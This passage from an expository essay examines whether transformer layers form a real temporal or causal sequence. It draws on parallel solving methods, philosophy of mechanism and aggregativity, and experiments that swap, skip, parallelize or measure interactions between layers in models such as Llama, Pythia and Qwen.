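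The order of dependence is still real, even though the computer worked on layer 3 before it had the right answer for layer 2. The 1 that it got for layer 3 in the first round isn't layer 3's output for this input. Every round uses the same equations, in which layer 3 takes its input from layer 2, and the correct values reach one more layer each round. The computer also uses those equations to decide when to stop, accepting the states only once each one fits the states below it. Jacobi iteration lets a computation start without its final inputs, but the result still depends on them.

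The method saves time when the guesses stop changing early, which more seriously challenges the idea that depth is a sequence. For DenseNets, image networks with many direct links between distant layers, Song and colleagues estimated a speedup of 2.1 times, though they simulated this figure instead of timing it. Adjacent layers in a DenseNet are connected, so the longest chain of dependence runs through every layer. But training left many connections so weak that an error in one layer's guess hardly affected later layers. *Accelerating Inference of Discrete Autoregressive Normalizing Flows by Selective Jacobi Decoding* (2025) reports a similar tolerance for earlier errors in another type of generative model.

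If a 24-layer network settled after 10 rounds, the machine would have reached its answer without a chain of 24 layer computations. The equations would still link all 24 layers, but the answer would not have needed 24 steps in a row. How quickly a network settles is therefore evidence of how strongly its layers depend on one another. Song and colleagues saw less benefit for residual networks, which are closer to a strict chain in which each state depends only on the one before. A transformer's residual stream is also such a chain, so it would probably gain little from plain Jacobi iteration.

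Later methods do better by predicting how an error in one state will affect the next. Gonzalez, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems*, show that several of them share one formula:

$$x_{t+1}^{(i+1)} = f_{t+1}\big(x_t^{(i)}\big) + A_{t+1}\big(x_t^{(i+1)} - x_t^{(i)}\big)$$

Here i counts the rounds of guessing, and f is the rule that maps each state to the next. The first term applies f to the old guess. The second corrects for how much the guess has changed, where A estimates how strongly that change affects the next state. Jacobi iteration sets A to zero, so it makes no correction. Newton's method uses the derivative of f as A, which takes more computation per round but may need fewer rounds.

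Each round of Newton's method is itself a chain of steps, but the steps are linear, so the chain can be shortened. Multiplying four matrices one after another takes three steps, but multiplying two pairs at the same time and then combining the products takes two. For 1,024 matrices, this method reduces 1,023 steps to 10. It works because the grouping doesn't affect the product, and because multiplying two matrices gives a single matrix of the same size. Similarly, adding 4 and then adding 1 can be replaced by the single step of adding 5. Nonlinear steps don't combine as neatly, since a quadratic function of a quadratic function is a quartic, and the expressions keep growing. A long chain in the graph of a linear computation may therefore reflect only how someone chose to write it down.

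Gonzalez (2026), in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, shows when nonlinear chains can benefit from this method. If the system is stable, so that small disturbances die out, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. If it is unstable, the guesses settle too slowly for the method to be worth using. The transformer's inventors called recurrent networks inherently sequential. Gonzalez shows that this is too strong, but some of these networks can be computed in parallel because their distant steps have little effect on one another.

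In transformers, this kind of speedup can reduce accuracy. In *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers*, Jiang, Cyr and colleagues (2026) improve guesses for several blocks of layers in parallel, then send a correction through a coarser network with fewer layers, still one layer at a time. For eight layers and a coarse network half as deep, the correction takes four serial steps. The researchers stop after a few cycles, which leaves errors in the forward pass and a bias in the training signal. Late in training, the bias does enough harm that they either add cycles or go back to running the layers in order.

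### Whether order is enough

Van Gelder would not accept a graph and a serial length as an account of time. In his view, the times of an abstract digital computer are only an ordered list. A dynamical model also has distances between times, and how much the system changes depends on how much time has passed. For example, people wagging both index fingers at low speeds can move them either in step or in opposition, but above a certain speed only the in-step pattern is stable. A list of finger positions in the right order would leave out the speed, which causes the switch.

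Transformers have features from both sides of this contrast. Their states are lists of numbers, and the distance between two states affects what happens next, which van Gelder counts as one mark of a dynamical system. But layer 6 doesn't follow layer 5 by any particular amount of time. Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, criticizes van Gelder for classifying neural networks as noncomputational when the researchers who work on them consider them computational. Eliasmith seems right. A transformer can be a computational system whose states are quantities and whose steps have an order but no particular timing.

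In *The Place of Time in Cognition*, Weiskopf finds two claims in the slogan that cognition happens in real time. The first is that a mind is in a new cognitive state at practically every instant. Weiskopf sees no reason to believe this, because many small physical changes may leave a thought unchanged. The second is that the duration of states and transitions matters. Weiskopf agrees that it matters to the animal, which has to react in time, but not that it has to matter to a theory of how the animal thinks. A theorist who wants to predict timing can add assumptions about how long each basic step takes. Even a model of decision making that van Gelder presented as an example has a free parameter for the time one comparison takes, which its inventors fitted to data.

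Timing can still be evidence about order. The cognitive scientist Allen Newell pointed out that neurons are slow relative to simple behavior, so only a limited number of steps can fit between a stimulus and a response. This argument uses the inequality for rounds in reverse, with a known clock time limiting the serial length.

Weiskopf's position is more secure for language models than for minds. Engineers can move a transformer's weights to another chip and get the same text, apart from small differences due to rounding, whereas nobody can easily move a thought from a brain to another material. Philosophers such as Piccinini call computation medium-independent, meaning that one can specify it without saying what physical material carries it out. On this account, order is part of the computation, but duration depends on the device. In the finger experiment, by contrast, the speed changes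 the phenomenon.

Machamer and colleagues give hardware a larger role in a brief remark about computers. They imagine a biologist who writes an algorithm to represent how the order of bases in DNA determines the order of amino acids in a protein. When someone programs the algorithm and runs it on hardware, they say, it becomes "an actual mechanism of a very different kind". Presumably the same holds for a forward pass on a chip, which fits Darden's point that mechanisms are active.

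But this gives one model as many temporal organizations as it has schedules. In some of them, the top layer starts computing before the bottom layer has finished processing the text. Most of these differences are irrelevant to explaining why the model produced a particular word, because the word would have been the same. The partial order is what all the valid schedules have in common.

### Causal order without durations

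Even if one ignores its timing, a running model has a causal order as well as the logical order of a formula. Statisticians and philosophers represent causal order with graphs in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A from outside, while holding the other variables fixed, would change B. The arrows normally form no loops, so they define a partial order, and they carry no durations. If a researcher overwrites layer 5's output during a run, layer 20's output will usually change, but overwriting layer 20's output doesn't change layer 5's. This asymmetry is the same under all five schedules. A written proof has no such asymmetry, because crossing out line 5 doesn't change what is written on line 20.

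The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to define "earlier" and "later" in terms of cause and effect. If that approach works, the causal order places layer 5 before layer 20 in time, but the temporal order it supplies is only partial. In the 12-computation example, the arrows leave 36 pairs unordered, while a clock on the machine would show which computation in each pair came first or whether they ran at the same time. Causal order also doesn't specify rates.

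It is reasonable to conclude that causal order can satisfy the mechanists' demand for order, at least along each chain, but not their demand for rate and duration. Even the claim about order holds only if training has made the layers depend on one another, which the arrows alone don't show.

### Two mistakes about layers and time

A layer number doesn't measure elapsed time. If the meaning of an ambiguous word settles at layer 6 of 24, it may not have settled a quarter of the way through the run, because layers can take unequal amounts of time and the server may have paused between layers 6 and 7 to work on another request. The vocabulary of some research makes the two easy to confuse. Jiang and colleagues treat layers as steps in time so that they can borrow methods for solving differential equations, but their equations count each layer as one unit of "time" by convention rather than by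 measurement. Matching layer numbers to the delays between brain areas needs the same caution.

The opposite mistake is to treat a hardware delay as part of the model's mechanism. If a chatbot takes eight seconds to reply, it may have written a long chain of thought first, or the request may have waited in a queue for seven of those seconds. As with the circadian clock, we can test this by changing only the schedule, with the weights and the text kept the same, and seeing whether the answer changes. A bubble in a pipeline can be removed without changing the answer, so it explains only why the answer was late.

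This test can also show that what looks like a scheduling detail is part of the computation. Training a model like Wang and colleagues' exactly would require going through the text one token at a time, because the model feeds the top layer's state back to the bottom. To avoid this, developers run several passes over the text, each processing all the tokens in parallel using the states from the pass before. In *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), pass k is exact for the first k tokens and approximate for the rest. The number of passes can affect what the model learns. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) reports that a model trained with only a few passes performs well with that number but gets worse as further passes approach the exact result. Such a model computes the exact version when it writes text, so it performs worse in use than in training.

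*ParaTTT* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of repeated computation. When a model applies the same layers in a loop, the chosen number of loops is part of the computation. Other models have an output defined as the point where the values stop changing. Their iterations are only a way of reaching that point, so a faster method of reaching it would not change the model.

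## Testing whether the order of layers matters

The arrows in a computation graph don't show whether layer 20 would do anything different without layer 5's update. Researchers can test this by rearranging the layers of a trained network and seeing how its output changes. The rationale comes from the philosophy of mechanisms. Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, contrasts mechanisms with aggregates, whose properties stay the same when someone reorganizes the parts. A fluid's concentration, for example, doesn't depend on which particle is where. If a network were an aggregate of its layers, their order would explain nothing about what the network does.

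Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, lists four conditions for a property to be aggregative. The property must stay the same when the parts are rearranged or exchanged for similar ones, change only in amount when parts are added or removed, and stay the same when the system is taken apart and reassembled. The parts also must not cooperate or interfere in producing it. The conditions apply to one property at a time. Restacking a pile of rocks, for example, can change its stability but not its mass. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, adds that a system can meet the conditions to different degrees, so we should ask which parts of a network's behavior survive a rearrangement, and how well.

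Wimsatt illustrates the conditions with a chain of amplifiers, and two cautions about the example also apply to layers. First, if one amplifier doubles a signal and the next triples it, the signal grows sixfold in either order, but only if both amplifiers are exactly linear, which real ones aren't. Second, swapping two amplifiers still leaves them in a chain. Wiring some of them side by side would change the total, so a test that only swaps parts can hide how much their organization matters.

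### Six tests on two layers

Suppose that the state is a single number h, that layer i doubles it, and that layer j adds its square:

$$f_i(h) = 2h, \qquad f_j(h) = h + h^2$$

The updates are then h for layer i and h² for layer j. The table shows what the main tests do to this network for starting values of 1 and 2.

| Test | What runs | Result from 1 | Result from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | i, then j | 6 | 20 |
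| Interchange | j, then i | 4 | 12 |
| Run in parallel | Both layers on the starting number, with both updates added to it | 3 | 8 |
| Skip layer i | j only | 2 | 6 |
| Skip layer j | i only | 2 | 4 |
| Replace i with a copy of j | j, then j | 6 | 42 |
| Replace j with a copy of i | i, then i | 4 | 8 |

Swapping two layers tests whether they commute, that is, whether they give the same result in either order. Skipping a layer tests whether the network needs that layer's update at all, but provides little evidence about order. Replacing one layer with another tests whether one can perform the other's function. Running layers in parallel gives them all the same input, so none can use another's output.

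Reversing or randomizing the order of layers extends the interchange test to a longer stretch of them. Reversal switches the order of every pair of layers, while randomizing leaves about half of the pairs in their original order.

The schedules in the previous section changed when a computer does each computation but kept the inputs the same. The tests in this section change those inputs, so they can change the answer.

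Replacing layer i with a copy of layer j doesn't change the result when the network starts from 1, because both layers turn 1 into 2. When it starts from 2, the result is 42 instead of 20. A test on a few inputs can therefore miss a large difference between two layers.

### Why small updates nearly commute

Real layers add an update to the state, and this makes them tolerant of swaps even when they do influence one another. If g_i and g_j are the updates, running i and then j gives

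$$f_j(f_i(h)) = h + g_i(h) + g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big).$$

When the first update is small, the last term is close to what layer j would have added anyway, plus a correction:

$$g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) \approx g_j(h) + g_j'(h)\,g_i(h)$$

Here g_j′ is the rate at which layer j's update changes as its input changes. The opposite order gives the same expression with i and j exchanged. Subtracting one from the other cancels h and both plain updates, which leaves

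$$f_j(f_i(h)) - f_i(f_j(h)) \approx g_j'(h)\,g_i(h) - g_i'(h)\,g_j(h).$$

Each term is a product of two quantities, and both are small if the updates are small and change slowly. Suppose the layers add only 0.1h and 0.1h². Starting from 1, running i and then j gives 1.221, while the opposite order gives 1.210. The updates are about 0.1 each, but swapping the layers changes the result by only 0.011. (At their original size, the formula predicts a difference of 1, and the true difference is 2, because the updates are too large for the approximation.)

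The other tests change the result more than a swap does. Running the small layers in parallel gives 1.2, which is off by 0.021, because it drops the product g_j′g_i with no second product to offset it. Skipping a layer loses a whole update of about 0.1. Replacing a layer changes the result by roughly the difference between two updates, which may be nearly as large. So when updates are small, a network should tolerate a swap better than a skip, even if every layer builds on the one before. But small errors can accumulate when many layers are reordered, since reversing ten layers changes the order of 45 pairs.

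In a real network the state is a vector, and g_j′ is a matrix called the Jacobian. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, estimated the most that each layer's Jacobian can stretch a small change in the layer's input. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, this factor averages about 18 in the first layer, falls to about 0.75 deep in the network and rises to 2.2 in the last layer. In Pythia-410M, it is close to 1 in the middle and reaches 12 at the end.

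The updates themselves can be large too. In *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) found that updates in the even smaller Pythia-160M averaged 39% of the size of the residual stream at an early point in training and 59% at the end.

Small updates therefore can't be the whole reason that real layers tolerate swaps. Garcia suggests two others. First, if neighboring layers do nearly the same thing, the two products in the formula cancel. They may also nearly cancel for layers that do different things, though the evidence for this is indirect. Second, the stretching factors describe the worst case, so a layer that can amplify some change twelvefold may hardly react to the change its neighbor makes.

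### Residual networks as ensembles of shallow paths

Researchers noticed this tolerance in image networks before there were transformers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied residual networks, in which each layer adds an update to a running state as a transformer's layers do. At each layer, a signal can either go through the layer or bypass it along the running sum. Three layers therefore give eight paths: one that bypasses everything, three through a single layer, three through two layers and one through all three. With n layers there are 2ⁿ paths, and, as *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) notes, the number that pass through exactly k layers is the binomial coefficient

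$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}.$$

Deleting a layer removes half of the paths and leaves the rest intact. In a chain with no bypasses, it would break the only path. Veit and colleagues deleted random layers from a network with 54 of them and found that the error rose smoothly. After they had removed ten, the error was still around 0.2, although only 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths were left, or about a thousandth (the paper mistakenly says about a millionth). The error also rose smoothly as they shuffled the layers further from their original order.

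An ensemble, a group of separate models that pool their answers, behaves this way when it loses members. Veit and colleagues concluded that the paths act like an ensemble and don't depend strongly on one another. They also found that most of the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights in training, comes from short paths. In a network with 110 layers, these paths were only 10 to 34 layers deep.

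These findings count against treating 110 layers as 110 necessary steps, but they don't show that the network is an aggregate. A path of 10 to 34 layers is still a long sequence. The paths also aren't really separate, because their contributions just add up only if the layers are linear. In the two-layer example, layer j receives 1 from the starting state and 1 from layer i's update. Squaring each and adding the results would give 2, but layer j squares their sum and gets 4.

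### What language models tolerate

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest set of these tests on language models. They worked mainly with Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, and BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that reads text but doesn't generate it. They left the first and last layers in place and altered progressively larger blocks of layers in the middle. They compare the layers to a row of painters who pass a canvas along, each adding a few strokes. Reordering the painters might put some of the background on top of the foreground without ruining the picture.

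Reversing the middle layers or putting them in random order (averaged over ten random orders) made performance decline gradually. Both did less damage than skipping the same layers, so a layer can be useful even when its input comes from a different layer than usual. Random order did less damage than reversal, as expected if the original order matters somewhat.

In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) altered every stretch of consecutive layers in the same Llama model. They measured the effect with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

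| Change to Llama2-7B | Layers affected | Perplexity | Layer steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6.2 | 32 |
| Shuffle | 15 to 25 | 9.1 | 32 |
| Run all in parallel | 17 to 27 | 9.3 | 23 |
| Run neighboring pairs in parallel | 4 to 29 | 9.1 | 19 |

Calvo González and colleagues say these results go against the classical belief that each layer builds more complex features from the features before it. They think several layers work at the same level of abstraction. The result for pairs supports a more limited conclusion. Running pairs in parallel between layers 4 and 29 removes the order within each pair but keeps the order of the pairs, and it lowers quality no more than shuffling a stretch less than half as long. The order of distant layers therefore seems to matter more than the order of close neighbors. The model still has to run in sequence, though perhaps in 19 steps instead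 of 32, and with a real loss of quality.

Changing the layers at either end does much more damage. Sun and colleagues found that skipping an early layer of Llama2-7B was catastrophic, and Calvo González and colleagues found that shuffling the early layers or the last two raised perplexity sharply. Garcia suggests that early layers specialize in processing the tokens and their positions, and late layers in predicting the output.

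Even middle layers don't tolerate changes equally well in every model. Sun and colleagues saw much the same pattern in Mistral-7B as in Llama, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) studies a different kind of model, which makes predictions from tables of data. Across 60 datasets, average accuracy fell from 0.806 to 0.650 when the layers ran in a shuffled order and to 0.682 when they ran in reverse. The original order was more accurate than the shuffled one on 58 of the datasets.

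### Arithmetic and the parallel test

Order matters more for some tasks than others. When Sun and colleagues ran Llama's middle layers in parallel, scores fell gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where they fell sharply. Reversing or skipping layers also hurt scores most on math and on ARC, a set of science exam questions. Tests of common sense were less sensitive, such as HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

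One GSM8K problem asks for the cost of three sets of clothes. When only three middle layers ran in parallel, the model still set up the right calculations but computed 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50. This is a single example, but order plausibly matters in multiplication, because some digits depend on carries from others.

However, the parallel test is flawed because Sun and colleagues averaged the layers' outputs instead of adding their updates. In the two-layer example starting from 1, both layers output 2, so averaging gives 2, whereas adding both updates gives 3. With ten layers, averaging shrinks each update to a tenth of its size. Some of the damage could therefore come from the smaller updates rather than from the loss of communication between layers.

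This also complicates a follow-up test, in which they fed the averaged output back through the same parallel layers several times. Performance improved, and the best number of repetitions was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers. They had predicted an improvement, reasoning that some layers contribute only after they receive the right input, as a painter of wheels might wait for someone to paint the car. But ten repetitions at a tenth of the strength would also restore the updates to about their original size, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Calvo González and colleagues add the updates at full size, which makes their results easier to interpret.

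### When replacement and interchange disagree

If two layers can trade places, one might expect either of them to be able to do the other's job. Garcia tested this by comparing a model's predictions before and after each change. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities p for the next token and the altered probabilities q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

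The divergence is zero if the predictions don't change. To test interchange, Garcia swaps the weights of two layers and averages the divergence over many prompts. To test replacement, Garcia copies each of the two layers over the other in turn and takes the larger of the two average divergences.

In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, interchanging layers 25 and 26 gave a divergence of 0.056, while replacement gave 0.334. The two layers do different work, but their order matters much less. Sun and colleagues found something similar when they replaced a block of middle layers with copies of the center one. This did more harm than any other change they made, and far more than leaving the layers out.

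In Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence was much smaller on both tests. Interchange still did less harm than replacement for all 31 pairs of neighbors, but most of the replacements were nearly harmless too. The difference matters to engineers who remove layers to make a model cheaper to run. Removing three layers from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 10% when the layers were chosen using interchange and by 48% when they were chosen using replacement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 40% and 39%.

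Garcia's results also suggest that order matters more when two layers are further apart. In Qwen3-8B, interchange did on average 37% as much damage as replacement for neighbors, 79% for layers two apart and 96% for layers three apart. So at a distance of three layers, keeping both layers in the wrong order has almost no advantage over replacement. This fits the finding that running layers in parallel harms Llama2-7B less when it is done in pairs than in long stretches.

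The gap between the two tests grows during training. In Pythia-410M, replacement exceeded interchange by an average of 0.035 before training and 0.263 at the end. In Pythia-1.4B, the gap grew from 0.034 to 0.403, though not steadily. The architecture stayed the same, which supports the view that training determines how the layers divide the work.

In GPT-2 Medium, the first layer stands out from the rest. Replacing a layer with its neighbor gave a divergence below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 neighboring pairs, but 2.60 for the first two layers.

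The same model fails Wimsatt's condition that the parts must not cooperate or interfere, because the effect of removing a layer depends on which others are present. Removing three particular middle layers individually raised perplexity by 5.1%, 5.4% and 6.5%, which add up to 17%. Removing all three together raised it by 22.3%.

### How the tests can mislead

Easy benchmarks can make order look less important than it is. In one test, Calvo González and colleagues ran nine pairs of layers in parallel in Llama2-7B. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, fell only from 80.1% to 78.3%. On MMLU, which has exam questions on many academic subjects, it fell from 45.8% to 35.2%. Guessing scores 50% on PIQA's two-way choices and 25% on MMLU's four-way choices. The model therefore lost about 6% of its advantage over guessing on PIQA and about half on MMLU. Someone who looked only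 at PIQA might conclude that the order within these pairs hardly mattered. (The layers in each pair weren't even fully separated, because in this version their feedforward networks shared the combined result of both layers' attention.)

The results also depend on the choice of text. On a varied set of prompts that included code and poetry, Garcia found that layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium were the best substitutes for each other, counting the first layer as 0. On text from Wikipedia, the best pair was layers 1 and 2.

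Tests can also exaggerate the importance of order. A rearranged layer may fail because it receives inputs it never received in training, even if the task doesn't need the original order. Sun and colleagues found that repeating the center layer pushed the state away from the range the middle layers share, which probably explains why repeating it did more harm than skipping the layers.

Retraining can show how much of the damage is of this kind. Calvo González and colleagues ran layers in parallel in Llama 3.2 3B, which cut its MMLU score to 84% of the original. Retraining only those layers raised it to 94%. Much of the task evidently didn't require the original order. But the retrained model is a new mechanism, so its success is weaker evidence about how the old one worked. The same caution applies to the main BERT results, because the standard evaluation retrains the model after the researchers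 alter it.

The skip test has a similar problem, because the damage depends both on how large the missing update was and on how strongly later layers react to its absence. Tao and colleagues separated the two in Pythia-160M. Skipping a layer changed the model's top choice for the next token 29% of the time early in training and 37% by the end. The effect grew because the updates had become larger, even though later layers had become slightly less sensitive to a disturbance of a given relative size. In a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, the effect of skipping a layer declined slightly over training, and a single test on a finished model can't reveal either trend.

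The most serious mistake is to treat robustness as proof that there is no sequence. Garcia argues that if two layers commute, neither can depend much on the other's output, so removing the weaker one should be safe. Garcia presents this as an informal argument backed by experiments, but it isn't logically valid. Two identical layers commute, since swapping them changes nothing, yet the second can depend heavily on the first. For example, two copies of layer j turn 1 into 6 when they run one after the other, but into 3 when they run in parallel. Commuting only requires the two products in the formula to be equal, and equal products can still be large.

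The order of Wimsatt's amplifiers also makes no difference, but it matters a great deal that they form a chain. Layers that behaved this way would have productive continuity, because each works on what the one before produced, but they would fail the criterion of order. The parallel test can detect this dependence on the chain, but the interchange test can't.

Redundancy can hide dependence too. A person can live with one kidney even if both were working before the other was lost. Similarly, a network may still perform well after a layer is removed or moved, even if later layers were using its output, because another layer supplies enough of the same information. Determining what the layers contribute jointly in an ordinary run requires a more direct measure, such as the connected component, the part of a computation that appears only when a given set of layers all act together.

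## Measuring how much later layers build on earlier ones

Suppose a network has four layers. The first adds 4 to the state, the second adds 0, the third adds 1, and the fourth adds the square of its input. Starting from 3, the state becomes 7, 7, 8 and then 72. Three of the layers change the result, but only the fourth adds a different amount because of the layers before it. It adds 64, whereas it would have added 9 to the original 3. The other layers add the same amounts whatever their input.

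Productive continuity requires layers that, like the fourth, use what earlier layers computed. A network could have 100 layers that all affect its output and still lack productive continuity if no layer used what another computed. Researchers have applied the term "effective depth" to several different quantities, so some results only seem to conflict.

### The connected component

Kim and Lim measure the connected component by comparing what a layer does with and without the layers before it. Take the earlier pair of layers, where layer i doubles the state and layer j adds its square. Starting from 1, layer i passes on 2, so layer j adds 4. Without layer i, it would have added 1. The difference is the connected component of the two layers:

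$$U_{\{i,j\}}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h) = 4 - 1 = 3$$

One can get the same number by running the network with some layers left out. If F^S(h) is the result of running only the layers in the set S, in their usual order, then

$$U_{\{i,j\}} = F^{\{i,j\}} - \big(F^{\{i\}} + F^{\{j\}}\big) + F^{\emptyset} = 6 - (2 + 2) + 1 = 3.$$

This expression subtracts each layer's separate result from the full result. Both single-layer results include the starting state, so subtracting them removes it one time too many, and the last term adds it back.

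Running two layers in parallel removes exactly their connected component, which gives 3 instead of 6. If layer j runs first, the connected component is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, and swapping the layers changes the result by 2, the difference between 3 and 1. The swap test can therefore miss dependence, because it measures only how much the connected component differs between the two orders, not its size.

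For three layers, one also has to remove what each pair does together:

$$U_{\{1,2,3\}} = F^{\{1,2,3\}} - \big(F^{\{1,2\}} + F^{\{1,3\}} + F^{\{2,3\}}\big) + \big(F^{\{1\}} + F^{\{2\}} + F^{\{3\}}\big) - F^{\emptyset}$$

Suppose the input is 1, layer 1 adds 1, and layer 2 adds 2, so layer 3 receives 4. The table divides up what layer 3 adds for two possible versions of that layer.

| Third layer | What it would add alone | Extra because layer 1 ran | Extra because layer 2 ran | Extra only because both ran | Total added |
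|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the state | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Adds the square of the state | 1 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

The doubling layer depends on each of the two earlier layers separately, so the three-way component is zero. Squaring 1 + 1 + 2 also produces a term that multiplies the two earlier updates together (2 × 1 × 2 = 4), and this term disappears if any of the three layers is missing.

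The same pattern of adding and subtracting works for any set of layers T:

$$U_T(h) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |S|}\, F^S(h)$$

Mathematicians call this inclusion–exclusion. Game theorists use the same formula to work out how much of a coalition's payoff exists only because all its members joined.

### How the connected component grows in training

Kim and Lim measured connected components in seven public models (five sizes of Pythia, plus OLMo-1B and Amber-7B) as they processed text from Wikipedia. They examined every stretch of two to six adjacent layers, at seven or eight points during training. The number of layers in a stretch is its order. The connected component is a vector, like the state, so they divided its length by the length of the last layer's actual update. In the two-layer example, this ratio is 3/4. The parts of an update can point in opposite directions (an update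 of 1 might consist of 5 and −4), so the ratio can exceed 1 and isn't a share of the update.

| Model | Order 2, start → end | Order 3, start → end | Order 6, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

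"Start" means random weights for Pythia and the earliest checkpoint the developers released for the other two families. At the start, the ratio falls by roughly half with each extra layer, but by the end that decline has mostly disappeared. The ratio rose for all 35 combinations of model and order while the architectures stayed the same, which is good evidence that training makes layers depend on one another. In Pythia-1.4B, the rise began only after about two billion tokens, so it isn't simply a result of the weights moving away from their random starting values.

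Some of the rise may come from earlier layers making larger changes rather than from later layers responding more strongly, though later layers would depend on earlier ones in either case. Kim and Lim adjust for the size of the last layer's update but not for the sizes of earlier layers' updates, and updates grew during training in the small Pythia model that Tao and colleagues studied.

To test whether the models use the connected component, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the residual stream just after the last layer in the stretch and let the remaining layers run. For comparison, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. In Pythia-6.9B, subtracting the order-3 component multiplied perplexity by 809, from 19.3 to about 15,600, while subtracting the random vector doubled it. Subtracting the connected component did more damage than subtracting the random vector in all 35 cases.

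But the amount of damage varies erratically. In the same model, the factor is 63 at order 4 and 1,472 at order 5. The margins are much narrower in Amber-7B, such as 1.1 against 1.04 at order 4. A random vector is also an easy comparison, because a random direction among thousands will mostly miss the ones that later layers use. A harder test would be to delete an equally long piece of what the last layer would have added anyway. The experiment therefore shows that the joint computation matters, but not that it matters more than what layers do separately.

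A weakly connected layer can still be essential. In Pythia-1B, layers 1 and 2 were the least connected pair of adjacent layers, but removing them raised perplexity from 30 to 233. Removing the most connected pair raised it only to 91.

The method has other limits. It needs 64 partial runs for a stretch of six layers, and the number doubles with each extra layer. It leaves out connections between distant layers, even though the order of distant layers seems to matter more than the order of neighboring ones. The partial runs also give layers inputs they would never receive in normal use. Kim and Lim cannot tell whether connected layers make a model more capable or whether learning to solve multi-step problems connects the layers.

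### Evidence that later layers mostly refine

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) reach a less favorable conclusion about depth in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They skipped one layer at a time, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, and measured how much each later layer's update changed. For the layer directly above the skipped one, this is the same ratio Kim and Lim calculate for pairs, except that Csordás and colleagues report the largest value across tokens and prompts instead of an average.

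Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed later updates considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Yet the layers in the second half were just as important for the model's output, so they evidently change the prediction without building much on one another.

In a second version, Csordás and colleagues skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Apart from some layers at the very top, skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect. If those layers were producing intermediate results for later tokens to use, skipping them should have disrupted those tokens.

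These findings are compatible with Kim and Lim's. In Pythia-410M, the connected components are strongest in a band of fairly early layers, and an average over the whole network can rise a lot while its upper half stays loosely connected.

Csordás and colleagues also looked for signs that harder problems use more layers. To find the birthplace of a novelist's spouse, for example, a model has to identify the spouse first, so one might expect the second step to happen in later layers. They calculated a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e_l on later computation:

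$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

If only layers 10 and 30 mattered, and mattered equally, the score would be 20. The score did not rise with the number of steps in a question or with the difficulty of math problems, though the test used only 20 examples at each level.

In another experiment, they tried to predict the states of a 48-layer Qwen model from those of a separately trained 28-layer one, using a linear map for each pair of layers. The predictions were most accurate between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. The larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers instead of adding new kinds of work at the end.

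This pattern depends on training. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on math problems, the models did use more depth for later steps. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that models also use their depth more effectively when developers add layers to the middle of the network during training.

### Other definitions of effective depth

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) defines effective depth as the layer where a network switches from building up its answer to refining it. The paper locates this switch in three ways. The first uses the angle between a layer's update and the current state, because an update that points against the state erases part of it, while one that points along the state strengthens it. The other two use the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to an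 intermediate state, skipping the remaining layers. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers.

| Effective depth is the layer where… | HellaSwag (common sense) | GSM8K (school math) | AIME 2024 (math contest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates switch from erasing to strengthening | 43 | 46 | 43 |
| The KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum | 60 | 58 | 58 |
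| The overlap between the top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3 | 61 | 60 | 60 |

The models used no more depth on the contest problems than on the common-sense questions. Models trained to write long chains of thought had no greater effective depth than their ordinary counterparts, so their better reasoning probably comes from writing more text rather than from deeper computation per token.

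The definition matters far more than the task here. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable. For one small model, the definition based on KL divergence gave layers 20, 1 and 24 on the three tasks. In *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026), by contrast, the first two definitions gave nearly the same result for one model writing code, at 74% and 70% of its depth.

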